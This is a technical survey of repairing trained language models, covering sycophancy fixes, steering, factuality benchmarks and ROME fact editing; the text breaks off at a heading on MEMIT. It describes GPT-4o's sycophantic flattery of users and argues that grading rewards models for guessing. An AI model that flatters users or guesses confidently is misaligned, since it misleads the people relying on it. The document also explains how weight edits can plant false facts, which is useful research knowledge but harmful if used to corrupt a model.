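# Post-hoc repair of language models for bias, factual accuracy and adversarial robustness

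## What it means to repair a trained language model

Post-hoc repair means correcting a specific fault in a language model after training, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. The fault may be a false statement, an unjustified difference in how the model treats social groups, or a safety rule that a cleverly worded prompt can bypass. Developers often find such faults late, because training sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights from example text, rather than a person writing the model line by line, and testing covers only a small fraction of what users will later type. Training a replacement is slow and expensive, and can introduce new faults.

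### A fault found after release

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update.

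OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was sycophantic, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised changes to training. It made them for GPT-5, released in August, by scoring the model's replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward during training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's fast, non-reasoning model, where lower is better.

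A prompt change is quick, but OpenAI concedes in the system card that it affects outputs less than further training does. The rollback worked because a good earlier version existed, but it removed any improvements from the update along with the flattery. Retraining took more than three months. It also produced a different model, so the drop from 0.145 to 0.052 cannot be attributed to the new reward alone. The remaining option, repair in the strict sense, is to keep the updated model and correct only the flattery.

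### The parts of a model that a repair can change

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes each prediction through a stack of layers. At each position in the text it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector at a pronoun can pick up the noun it stands for. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, then processes each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds a vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active the neuron is. Gu, Zhang and colleagues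 (2026) call this the write vector in *Mind the Gaps*. The numbers the model computes as it runs are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every input.

After the last layer, an output matrix $W$ converts the final vector $h$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell = W h$$

These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. A fault becomes visible here, as a wrong token with a higher logit than the right one. Gu and colleagues give the example of a coding model that still passes an argument called `loop` to a function, although a newer release of the library has removed it. At the decisive position the model should close the bracket, but the comma has the higher logit. The lead of the right token over the wrong one is

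$$(W_{\text{right}} - W_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot h$$

where $W_{\text{right}}$ and $W_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two tokens' rows of the output matrix. A repair has to make this number positive, either by changing $W$ or by changing something earlier that alters $h$. For a given $h$, the effect of a change to $W$ is exactly calculable. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, a framework for repairing biased and toxic output, exploit this to guarantee a margin at the position they repair. The drawback is that the same matrix produces every token the model ever writes. A change in an early layer passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the logits, so its effect is harder to calculate in advance.

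The commonest way to change weights is fine-tuning: further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can move every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of the matrices, in the form

$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and an inner width (the rank) of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million. That makes it cheap. It does not make it narrow in effect, because the addition takes part in the processing of every input.

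To see whether a repair has done general damage, researchers usually measure perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If perplexity rises after a repair, that is a sign that the repair damaged the model.

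### The repair problem

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, state the problem formally. They write for distilled models, small ones trained to imitate a larger one, but the statement fits any model. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before the repair and $\theta$ the weights after it. Let $R(v;\theta)$ measure how badly the model violates the target behaviour on a test case $v$, and let $C(x;\theta)$ measure its capability on ordinary input $x$, for instance by perplexity, so that lower is better for both. The repaired model must satisfy

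$$\mathbb{E}_v[R(v;\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_v[R(v;\theta_0)]$$

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_x[C(x;\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_x[C(x;\theta_0)]\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

A repair must not increase the expected violation, and it may change capability by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. An unmodified model already meets both conditions, so a repair method must also reduce the violation as far as it can while satisfying them. Shubham and colleagues do this with an update based on the curvature of the model's loss.

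Much depends on $\varepsilon$, for which they fix no value. In their largest loss of capability, a version of GPT-2 with 340 million parameters went from a perplexity of 19.20 to 19.50, a rise of 1.56%. A tolerance of 2% would accept that repair and a tolerance of 1% would reject it. (Their abstract puts the cost at under 1%, which holds for most of their runs but not all.)

Using averages in the two conditions is a bigger simplification. An average violation is a suitable measure for a fault that appears across many similar prompts. But social bias is a difference between groups, which an overall average can conceal, and resistance to attack depends on the worst prompt an attacker can find, so $R$ needs another definition for those faults. Average capability can also stay level while particular skills improve or decline. *RESCUE* (2026) reports a test of repairing five error patterns in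 a model one after another. Qwen3-8B's combined benchmark score barely changed, from 66.63% to 66.25%, but its score fell by four points on one set of hard reasoning tasks and rose by two on a commonsense test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 48% to 42% on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks and rose from 73% to 76% on the easier one. Shifts of a few points may be partly noise, but a single overall figure can hide side effects like the six-point loss in mathematics.

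In practice, a repair therefore has to work on the reported case, carry over to similar cases, and leave dissimilar ones alone. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) calls these requirements efficacy, generalisation and locality. For the GPT-4o fault, a successful repair would end the flattery in the conversations that users complained about and in others worded differently, while leaving the model able to agree with a user who is right. Generalisation requires extra work because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a patch fitted to one phrasing depends on the activations which that phrasing produces. They therefore fit each patch to four renderings of the same prompt. Generalisation also conflicts with locality, since a change that affects more cases is more likely to affect some that it shouldn't. No formula determines which cases count as similar, so whoever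 commissions the repair has to decide, though in practice the decision usually follows from the choice of test prompts.

The language of faults and patches comes from software engineering. *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization* (Jones, Harrold and Stasko, 2002) coloured each statement of a program by the tests that ran it, from red for mostly failing tests to green for mostly passing ones. In its small example, a program meant to return the middle of three numbers, the faulty line is the reddest. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied the same calculation to neurons in image classifiers, counting how often each was active when the network was wrong and when it was right. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced a tool that searched for new values for a few suspect weights and scored each candidate on the errors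 it fixed and the correct answers it kept. It cut one image classifier's most common confusion by 27.5%. Sohn and colleagues also doubted whether "fault" was the right word, since programmers make errors in code while a network's misbehaviour emerges from training. Sotoudeh and Thakur then found a way to compute the smallest change to a single layer that provably corrects a given list of inputs. It is still unclear how well this approach of locating a fault and then patching it applies to language models. Gu and colleagues compared the neurons that an attribution method identifies as responsible for a failure with the neurons best able to carry a fix, and the overlap between the two top lists (shared members divided by all members) was only 0.15 to 0.20.

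### Four places to intervene

The prompt is the easiest place to start repairing a model. Anyone who can send text to the model can add or remove an instruction there without access to the weights. However, other text in the conversation can weaken the instruction's effect, including text from users trying to get around it.

Changing the weights replaces some matrix $W$ in the model, whether the output matrix or one inside a layer:

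$$W' = W + \Delta W$$

The methods differ in how they choose $\Delta W$. Fine-tuning finds it by gradient descent, and LoRA restricts it to the product $BA$. Hsu and colleagues, in one of their two variants, confine each edit to the main directions of the output matrix, so that the row of a rare token cannot change on its own. Gu and colleagues alter only the write vectors of selected neurons. Their method raised the average share of coding tasks solved from 20.1% to 66.7% and took 2.7 seconds per repair. A weight edit adds no computation when the model runs, and every copy of the edited model includes it. Making one requires full access to the weights, so only the developer can do it unless the weights are available for anyone to download.

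Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) derived the vector from a single pair of opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) took the average difference over many pairs. In the notation of *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), slightly simplified, with $h_\ell(x)$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ on input $x$, the recipe is

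$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i^{-})\big), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Each $x_i^{+}$ shows the behaviour and its partner $x_i^{-}$ shows the opposite. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour.

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested steering on sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update. They built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 question pairs and subtracted it at one middle layer of two open-weight models. The test gave each model a user's opinion on a philosophical question and two possible answers. Unsteered, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time, and steering lowered that by 8.9 percentage points, a real but modest repair. In Qwen 3 32B, which started at 84%, random vectors of the same strength also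 reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any way. To check locality, they gave the steered Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, and it still got all sixteen right. Strength matters a good deal, and another vector at a higher setting made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" in a loop. Steering requires reading and changing the activations of a running model, which in practice means having its weights. Removing the vector restores the original model exactly.

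Decoding is the step that picks a token from the model's probabilities, and a repair can change the rule for picking. Contrastive decoding compares the model with a weaker one and favours tokens on which the stronger model has the larger advantage:

$$\text{score}(t) = \log p_{\text{strong}}(t) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(t)$$

Shubham and colleagues use the question of where fortune cookies come from, with San Francisco as the correct answer and China as the popular mistake. Suppose the strong model gives "China" a probability of 0.45 and "San" 0.30. Ordinary decoding would most likely pick the mistake. If the weak model gives them 0.60 and 0.10, their scores, the log ratios of strong-model to weak-model probability, are −0.29 and 1.10, so the method picks "San". The rule applies only to tokens that have a reasonably high probability under the strong model. Without that filter, the method could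 pick a nonsensical token because its probability was even lower under the weak model. The method needs the token probabilities of two models with a common vocabulary, but not their weights, and it has to run the weak model for every token.

### Neighbouring techniques

General alignment training has a wider aim than repair. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's preferences between replies and shifts its behaviour broadly. Hsu and colleagues do not count RLHF as targeted repair because it needs large preference datasets and nobody can trace a particular change back to a particular fault. But alignment and repair can use the same algorithms. In *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, Li and Wang (2025) compare repair methods that include direct preference optimisation, a standard alignment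 method, and IRepair, which updates only the parts of the model most responsible for a fault. Direct preference optimisation counts as repair in their study because they aim it at one fault, toxic output, and then check perplexity for damage.

An output filter screens a model's text and blocks or rewrites the faults it detects. Users may never see these faults, but the model still produces them, and anyone who runs it without the filter will be exposed to them. Li and Wang add that such runtime controls often slow the system down.

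Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data, such as a person's private records. The natural comparison is with a model trained without those data. Repair has no such comparison, because the fault may have no identifiable source in the data and because forgetting is often not enough. A model that has lost a false belief about fortune cookies may replace it with another one. Unlearning and repair overlap when developers can identify the training examples behind a failure. Shubham and colleagues build on earlier work that repaired models by reducing the influence of such examples, but they needed a different method because the training data of a released model are often unavailable.

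## Factual accuracy: what counts as an error and how it is measured

The repair problem needs a measure $R$ of how badly a model violates the target behaviour. For false statements, $R$ is hard to define because researchers use words like accuracy, truthfulness and hallucination for four different properties, and a repair that improves one may not improve the others.

### Four notions of accuracy

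Factuality is agreement with the world, as judged by an outside source such as an encyclopedia, while faithfulness is agreement with a text in the prompt, whether or not that text is true. A model's internal activations may distinguish a true statement from a false one even when the model outputs the false one. A model with calibrated abstention answers when it is likely to be right and declines when it isn't, based on confidence estimates that match how often it is right.

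Of these, what a model represents internally is the hardest to observe. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, did not try to judge whether a model "knows" an answer, because interpretability research offered no systematic way to tell. Partial measurements now exist. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to its answer choices as a measure of its internal confidence. After rescaling, these probabilities predicted both the model's error rate and its abstentions. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer. This is evidence that confidence is a usable signal of reliability, though it doesn't reveal which fact the model would otherwise have given.

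An outdated answer can be false without being a hallucination. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, the model replies that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. The answer is false because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it agrees with everything the model learned, so the benchmark doesn't count it as a hallucination. This distinction affects the choice of repair. Teaching the model to decline more often might stop it from giving the outdated answer, but it can't give the correct one without new information.

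Contested claims are hard to score because there is no agreed outside source to check them against. In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues apply a strict standard of literal truth about the real world, under which "Libras have friendly personalities" is false regardless of what astrologers believe. This standard works for astrology but much less well for questions that historians still dispute. Bang and colleagues ask only whether some part of the training data supports a statement, so both sides of a controversy can pass, and so can a widespread mistake. A model that repeats the common belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis fails TruthfulQA but has not hallucinated by Bang and colleagues' definition.

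When a supplied document contradicts what the model learned, a response can be correct but unfaithful to the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that dates Google's founding to 2001, to which the model responds with 1998. Someone who wants a summary of the document needs 2001, preferably with a warning, while someone who wants to know about Google needs 1998. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering methods, includes a test set that deliberately contradicts the model's knowledge and requires the model to answer from the text. In another set, the documents contradict themselves and the model must point out the conflict. A third set omits the necessary information, and the model must decline to answer. A repair that made a model rely more on what it had learned would probably lower its score on the first set, even if it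 improved answers to questions asked without a document.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The Google answer is an intrinsic hallucination, which is output that the input contradicts or doesn't support. Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. In their example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist, and the model praises its unique collection of novels.

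The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still uses "extrinsic" in an older sense, for an addition that a reader cannot verify against the source document. If a summary adds the author's correct year of birth, that addition is extrinsic only in this older sense. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" for any confident answer that isn't true, which would include the Tokyo answer. Hallucination rates from papers with different definitions are therefore not comparable.

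The newer definition is hard to apply in practice because few people outside the developer can search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. To test how models handle gaps in their knowledge, they ask about invented things, where the only right response is to decline to answer.

### TruthfulQA

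TruthfulQA targets imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model assigns high probability because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer about glass. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them first, for a total of 817 in 38 categories.

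In the main version of the test, the model writes a short answer, and a human or a fine-tuned model judges whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. The best model of 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human participant scored 94% and 87%.

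Papers on repair often use the multiple-choice versions, which need no judge. *LoFiT* (2024), a paper on a fine-tuning method, sets out how they work. In MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones. The model never sees them as a list. The tester computes the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question, and the model scores 1 if the true answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. MC2 allows several true answers. With $T$ for the set of true answers and $F$ for the false ones, the score on question $q$ is

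$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T \cup F} p(a \mid q)}$$

The same small repair can change MC1 a lot and MC2 only slightly. Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, and two false ones 0.04 and 0.01. MC2 is 0.50, and MC1 is 0 if it compares the likelier true answer with both false ones. A repair that lowers the likelier false answer from 0.04 to 0.029 raises MC1 from 0 to 1 but MC2 only from 0.50 to 0.56.

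Neither version measures what the model would write in its own words. The reference answers are also imperfect. One outside researcher disagreed with 7% of a sample of them, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of another outside researcher's answers as false. Bang and colleagues say that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data and no longer separates strong models well. Because it concentrates on misconceptions, a model could also do very well on it and still make up other facts, such as birthdays.

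### SimpleQA and FActScore

SimpleQA covers that kind of recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it as a set of 4,326 short questions, which models usually have to answer without a search engine. A second language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$ is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and $a$ the share it attempts, the combined F-score is the harmonic mean of $c$ and $c/a$, which simplifies to

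$$F = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

A model that attempts 75% of the questions and answers 45% of all questions correctly has an F-score of 0.51. Attempting one more question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds $F/2$, here about 26%. The F-score takes abstention into account, but a model can still raise it on average by guessing when its chance of being right is well below 50%.

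*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found wrong reference answers in the SimpleQA benchmark, as well as 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Almost a third of the benchmark's questions had a date as the answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues also ran the automatic grader ten times on each reply and examined the replies for which its grades were inconsistent. One of these gave an astronomer's classification rate as 180 stars an hour, when the reference answer was 200. Their cleaned version has 1,000 questions, selected partly because leading models got them wrong, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the original.

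*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' 2026 leaderboard for the benchmark with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%, which together with its index score implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong and declined to answer only about 9%.

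When SimpleQA came out, it was an open question whether results on short answers carry over to long ones. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, measures the accuracy of long answers directly and was first applied to biographies. A language model splits each answer into atomic facts, statements with one piece of information each, and checks them against Wikipedia. "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, discovered polonium and won three Nobel Prizes" contains three atomic facts. Wikipedia supports only the first two, so the sentence scores 0.67. The evaluated model's FActScore is its average score over all responses in which it didn't decline to answer.

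FActScore measures only precision. In its basic form, a biography consisting of two safe facts gets full marks, and declining to answer is not penalized. True statements that Wikipedia lacks count as errors, and a wrong middle name counts as much as a false criminal conviction. A repair can raise the score simply by making the model say less, so the number of facts per response should be reported with it.

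### Measuring the correction of a single fact

Averages over thousands of questions are useless to a developer who wants to correct one fact. For knowledge editing, which changes a model's answer about one fact without general retraining, researchers test the edited model on prompts at different distances from the correction. Suppose the edit replaces Tokyo with Paris as host of the latest Summer Olympics:

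| Measure | Example prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The latest Summer Olympics took place in | Paris is more probable than Tokyo |
| Generalisation | The city that most recently hosted the Summer Games is | Paris is more probable than Tokyo |
| Specificity | The 1964 Summer Olympics took place in | Tokyo is still more probable than Paris |
| Logical consequences | The continent that hosted the latest Summer Olympics is | Europe is more probable than Asia |

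Each score is the share of prompts that pass. Specificity is what Sotoudeh and Thakur call locality. The 1964 question is a hard test of specificity because its right answer is the word that the edit suppresses elsewhere. Almost any edit would look specific if it were tested on unrelated questions, such as one about the boiling point of water.

Comparing two probabilities is a lenient test. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 and "Tokyo" 0.01, the edit passes even though the model will most likely write something else. Stricter tests therefore look at the text the model generates. Consequences are harder to test thoroughly, because one fact has indefinitely many of them and some depend on other facts that the model may never have learned. A model can also fail the test of consequences while passing the other three if the edit has taught it little more than a new sentence ending.

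### Does grading teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's blog post, argues more broadly that the usual way of grading models helps keep them hallucinating.

Their argument starts with pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Even error-free data would leave it making errors, they argue, because producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above a certain cut-off. If $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is that classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, then

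$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The next premise is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

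Later training could in principle remove these errors by teaching the model to decline to answer. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination to the way models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. Under such grading, a guess with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q$, and declining scores 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Their argument also assumes that developers choose data, methods and models by these scores, and so favor models that guess.

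*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, illustrates the problem with an experiment. Four models went through every SimpleQA question, first answering normally and then using a simple check, answering twice and declining if the two answers disagreed. The net score is the share right minus the share wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
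|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check improved every net score and lowered every accuracy figure. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state the scoring rule in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint prints it as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure and answers anyway has an expected score of

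$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

and should decline. At 80% the expected score is 0.2, and it should answer. In general an answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $(q-t)/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $q$ exceeds $t$.

### Objections and later evidence

The claim that benchmarks influence developers' choices is the least well supported part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing those scores caused. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another cause, which is that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so models trained on their preferences learn to sound sure. Changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't remove that pressure. One-off facts don't explain every hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models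 often invent references to publications, even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places, and suggest that neural networks may store such information badly.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues don't count declining to answer as an error, so the two results are compatible.

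The four models in the *Nature* experiment declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but without the consistency check all of them had negative scores at 0.75 and 0.9, worse than if they had declined every question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though there was little room for an increase. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although the rule requires it to rise. The prompt's wording affected these models' abstention far more than the threshold did, so a higher abstention rate after a repair is not by itself evidence of better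 calibration.

Training can do better than a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced an earlier failure to a detail of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several replies to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two different rewards, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty for an error has the same effect on training as a 1-point penalty. He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model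 clearly responded to the target, but its accuracy at the highest setting was still below the 90% requested.

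## Correcting individual facts by editing the model

To correct a model's outdated answer, someone has to supply the new fact. Knowledge editing usually adds that fact by changing a small part of the model's weights, which requires some idea of how those weights store facts.

### MLP blocks as key-value stores

An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Let $k$ be the vector in the middle, which has one number per neuron. From here on, let $W$ be the second matrix, whose columns are the neurons' write vectors. The block adds

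$$v = Wk$$

to the residual stream. One can read this as a lookup in which $k$ is a key and $v$ is the value stored under it. Geva and colleagues described MLP layers this way in 2021, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned the idea into a hypothesis about facts. When a model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", they proposed, its middle MLP blocks look up the subject at the subject's last token and return vectors that contain its properties. Attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Seattle".

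Their main evidence came from causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal, and they record all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer identify which landmark the prompt is about. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded activations, then measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

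Tracing reveals where information passes while the model runs, which may not be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it at nine layers using ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method. If edits work best where the model stores a fact, they should succeed more often at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

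That comparison is slightly unfair to tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods, metrics and models. A likely reason is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so a new vector written at one layer can outweigh an old one from another. Gu and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons responsible for a failure and those where a fix works best, which fits this explanation. In practice, someone who wants to edit a model can ignore tracing and try a few layers.

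### ROME: writing one fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes the weight matrix $W$ in one middle layer so that a subject's key returns a new value. For example, it could change the value returned for the Space Needle's key to encode the false claim that the Space Needle is in Paris.

ROME first finds the subject's key, $k_*$, by running the model on the subject's name after each of about 50 short random texts and averaging the keys at the name's last token. It then finds a value, $v_*$, that will produce the new answer. Keeping the weights fixed, ROME uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes "Paris" likely when substituted for the block's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

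The third step is to store the pair. Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the keys and values already in the matrix, and assume that $W$ is their least-squares fit, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The new matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while getting the new one exactly right:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

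With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so the change is $\Delta W = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The constraint then determines $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

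This update is a column times a row, which is why it is called "rank-one". Nobody can list all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

A case with two-dimensional keys shows how an edit can spill over. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, let $k_* = (1, 0)$, and write $r = v_* - Wk_*$ for the full correction. The formula reduces to $\Delta W = r k_*^\top$. Now take the key of some other landmark, $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$, which also has length 1 and has a cosine of 0.6 with $k_*$. Its value changes by

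$$\Delta W k' = 0.6\, r$$

The other landmark receives 60% of the correction, perhaps enough to move it to Paris as well.

$C$ is meant to limit this. Suppose $k'$ is common in the Wikipedia sample, so that $C = I + 9k'k'^\top$. The same formula then moves $k'$ by only about $0.09\,r$, while $k_*$ still gets the whole correction. Keys that are rare in the sample get much less protection.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. Falsehoods make a stricter test than true corrections because the unedited model gives them a low probability, so success is more likely to come from the edit than from what the model had already learned. On GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks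 in the same city, the true answer was still the more probable one 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also scored 100% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on the neighbours.

These figures compare two probabilities, and the results were odder when the model generated free text. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. ROME's edits also worked in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and said it was not meant for large-scale use.

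### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: many facts at once

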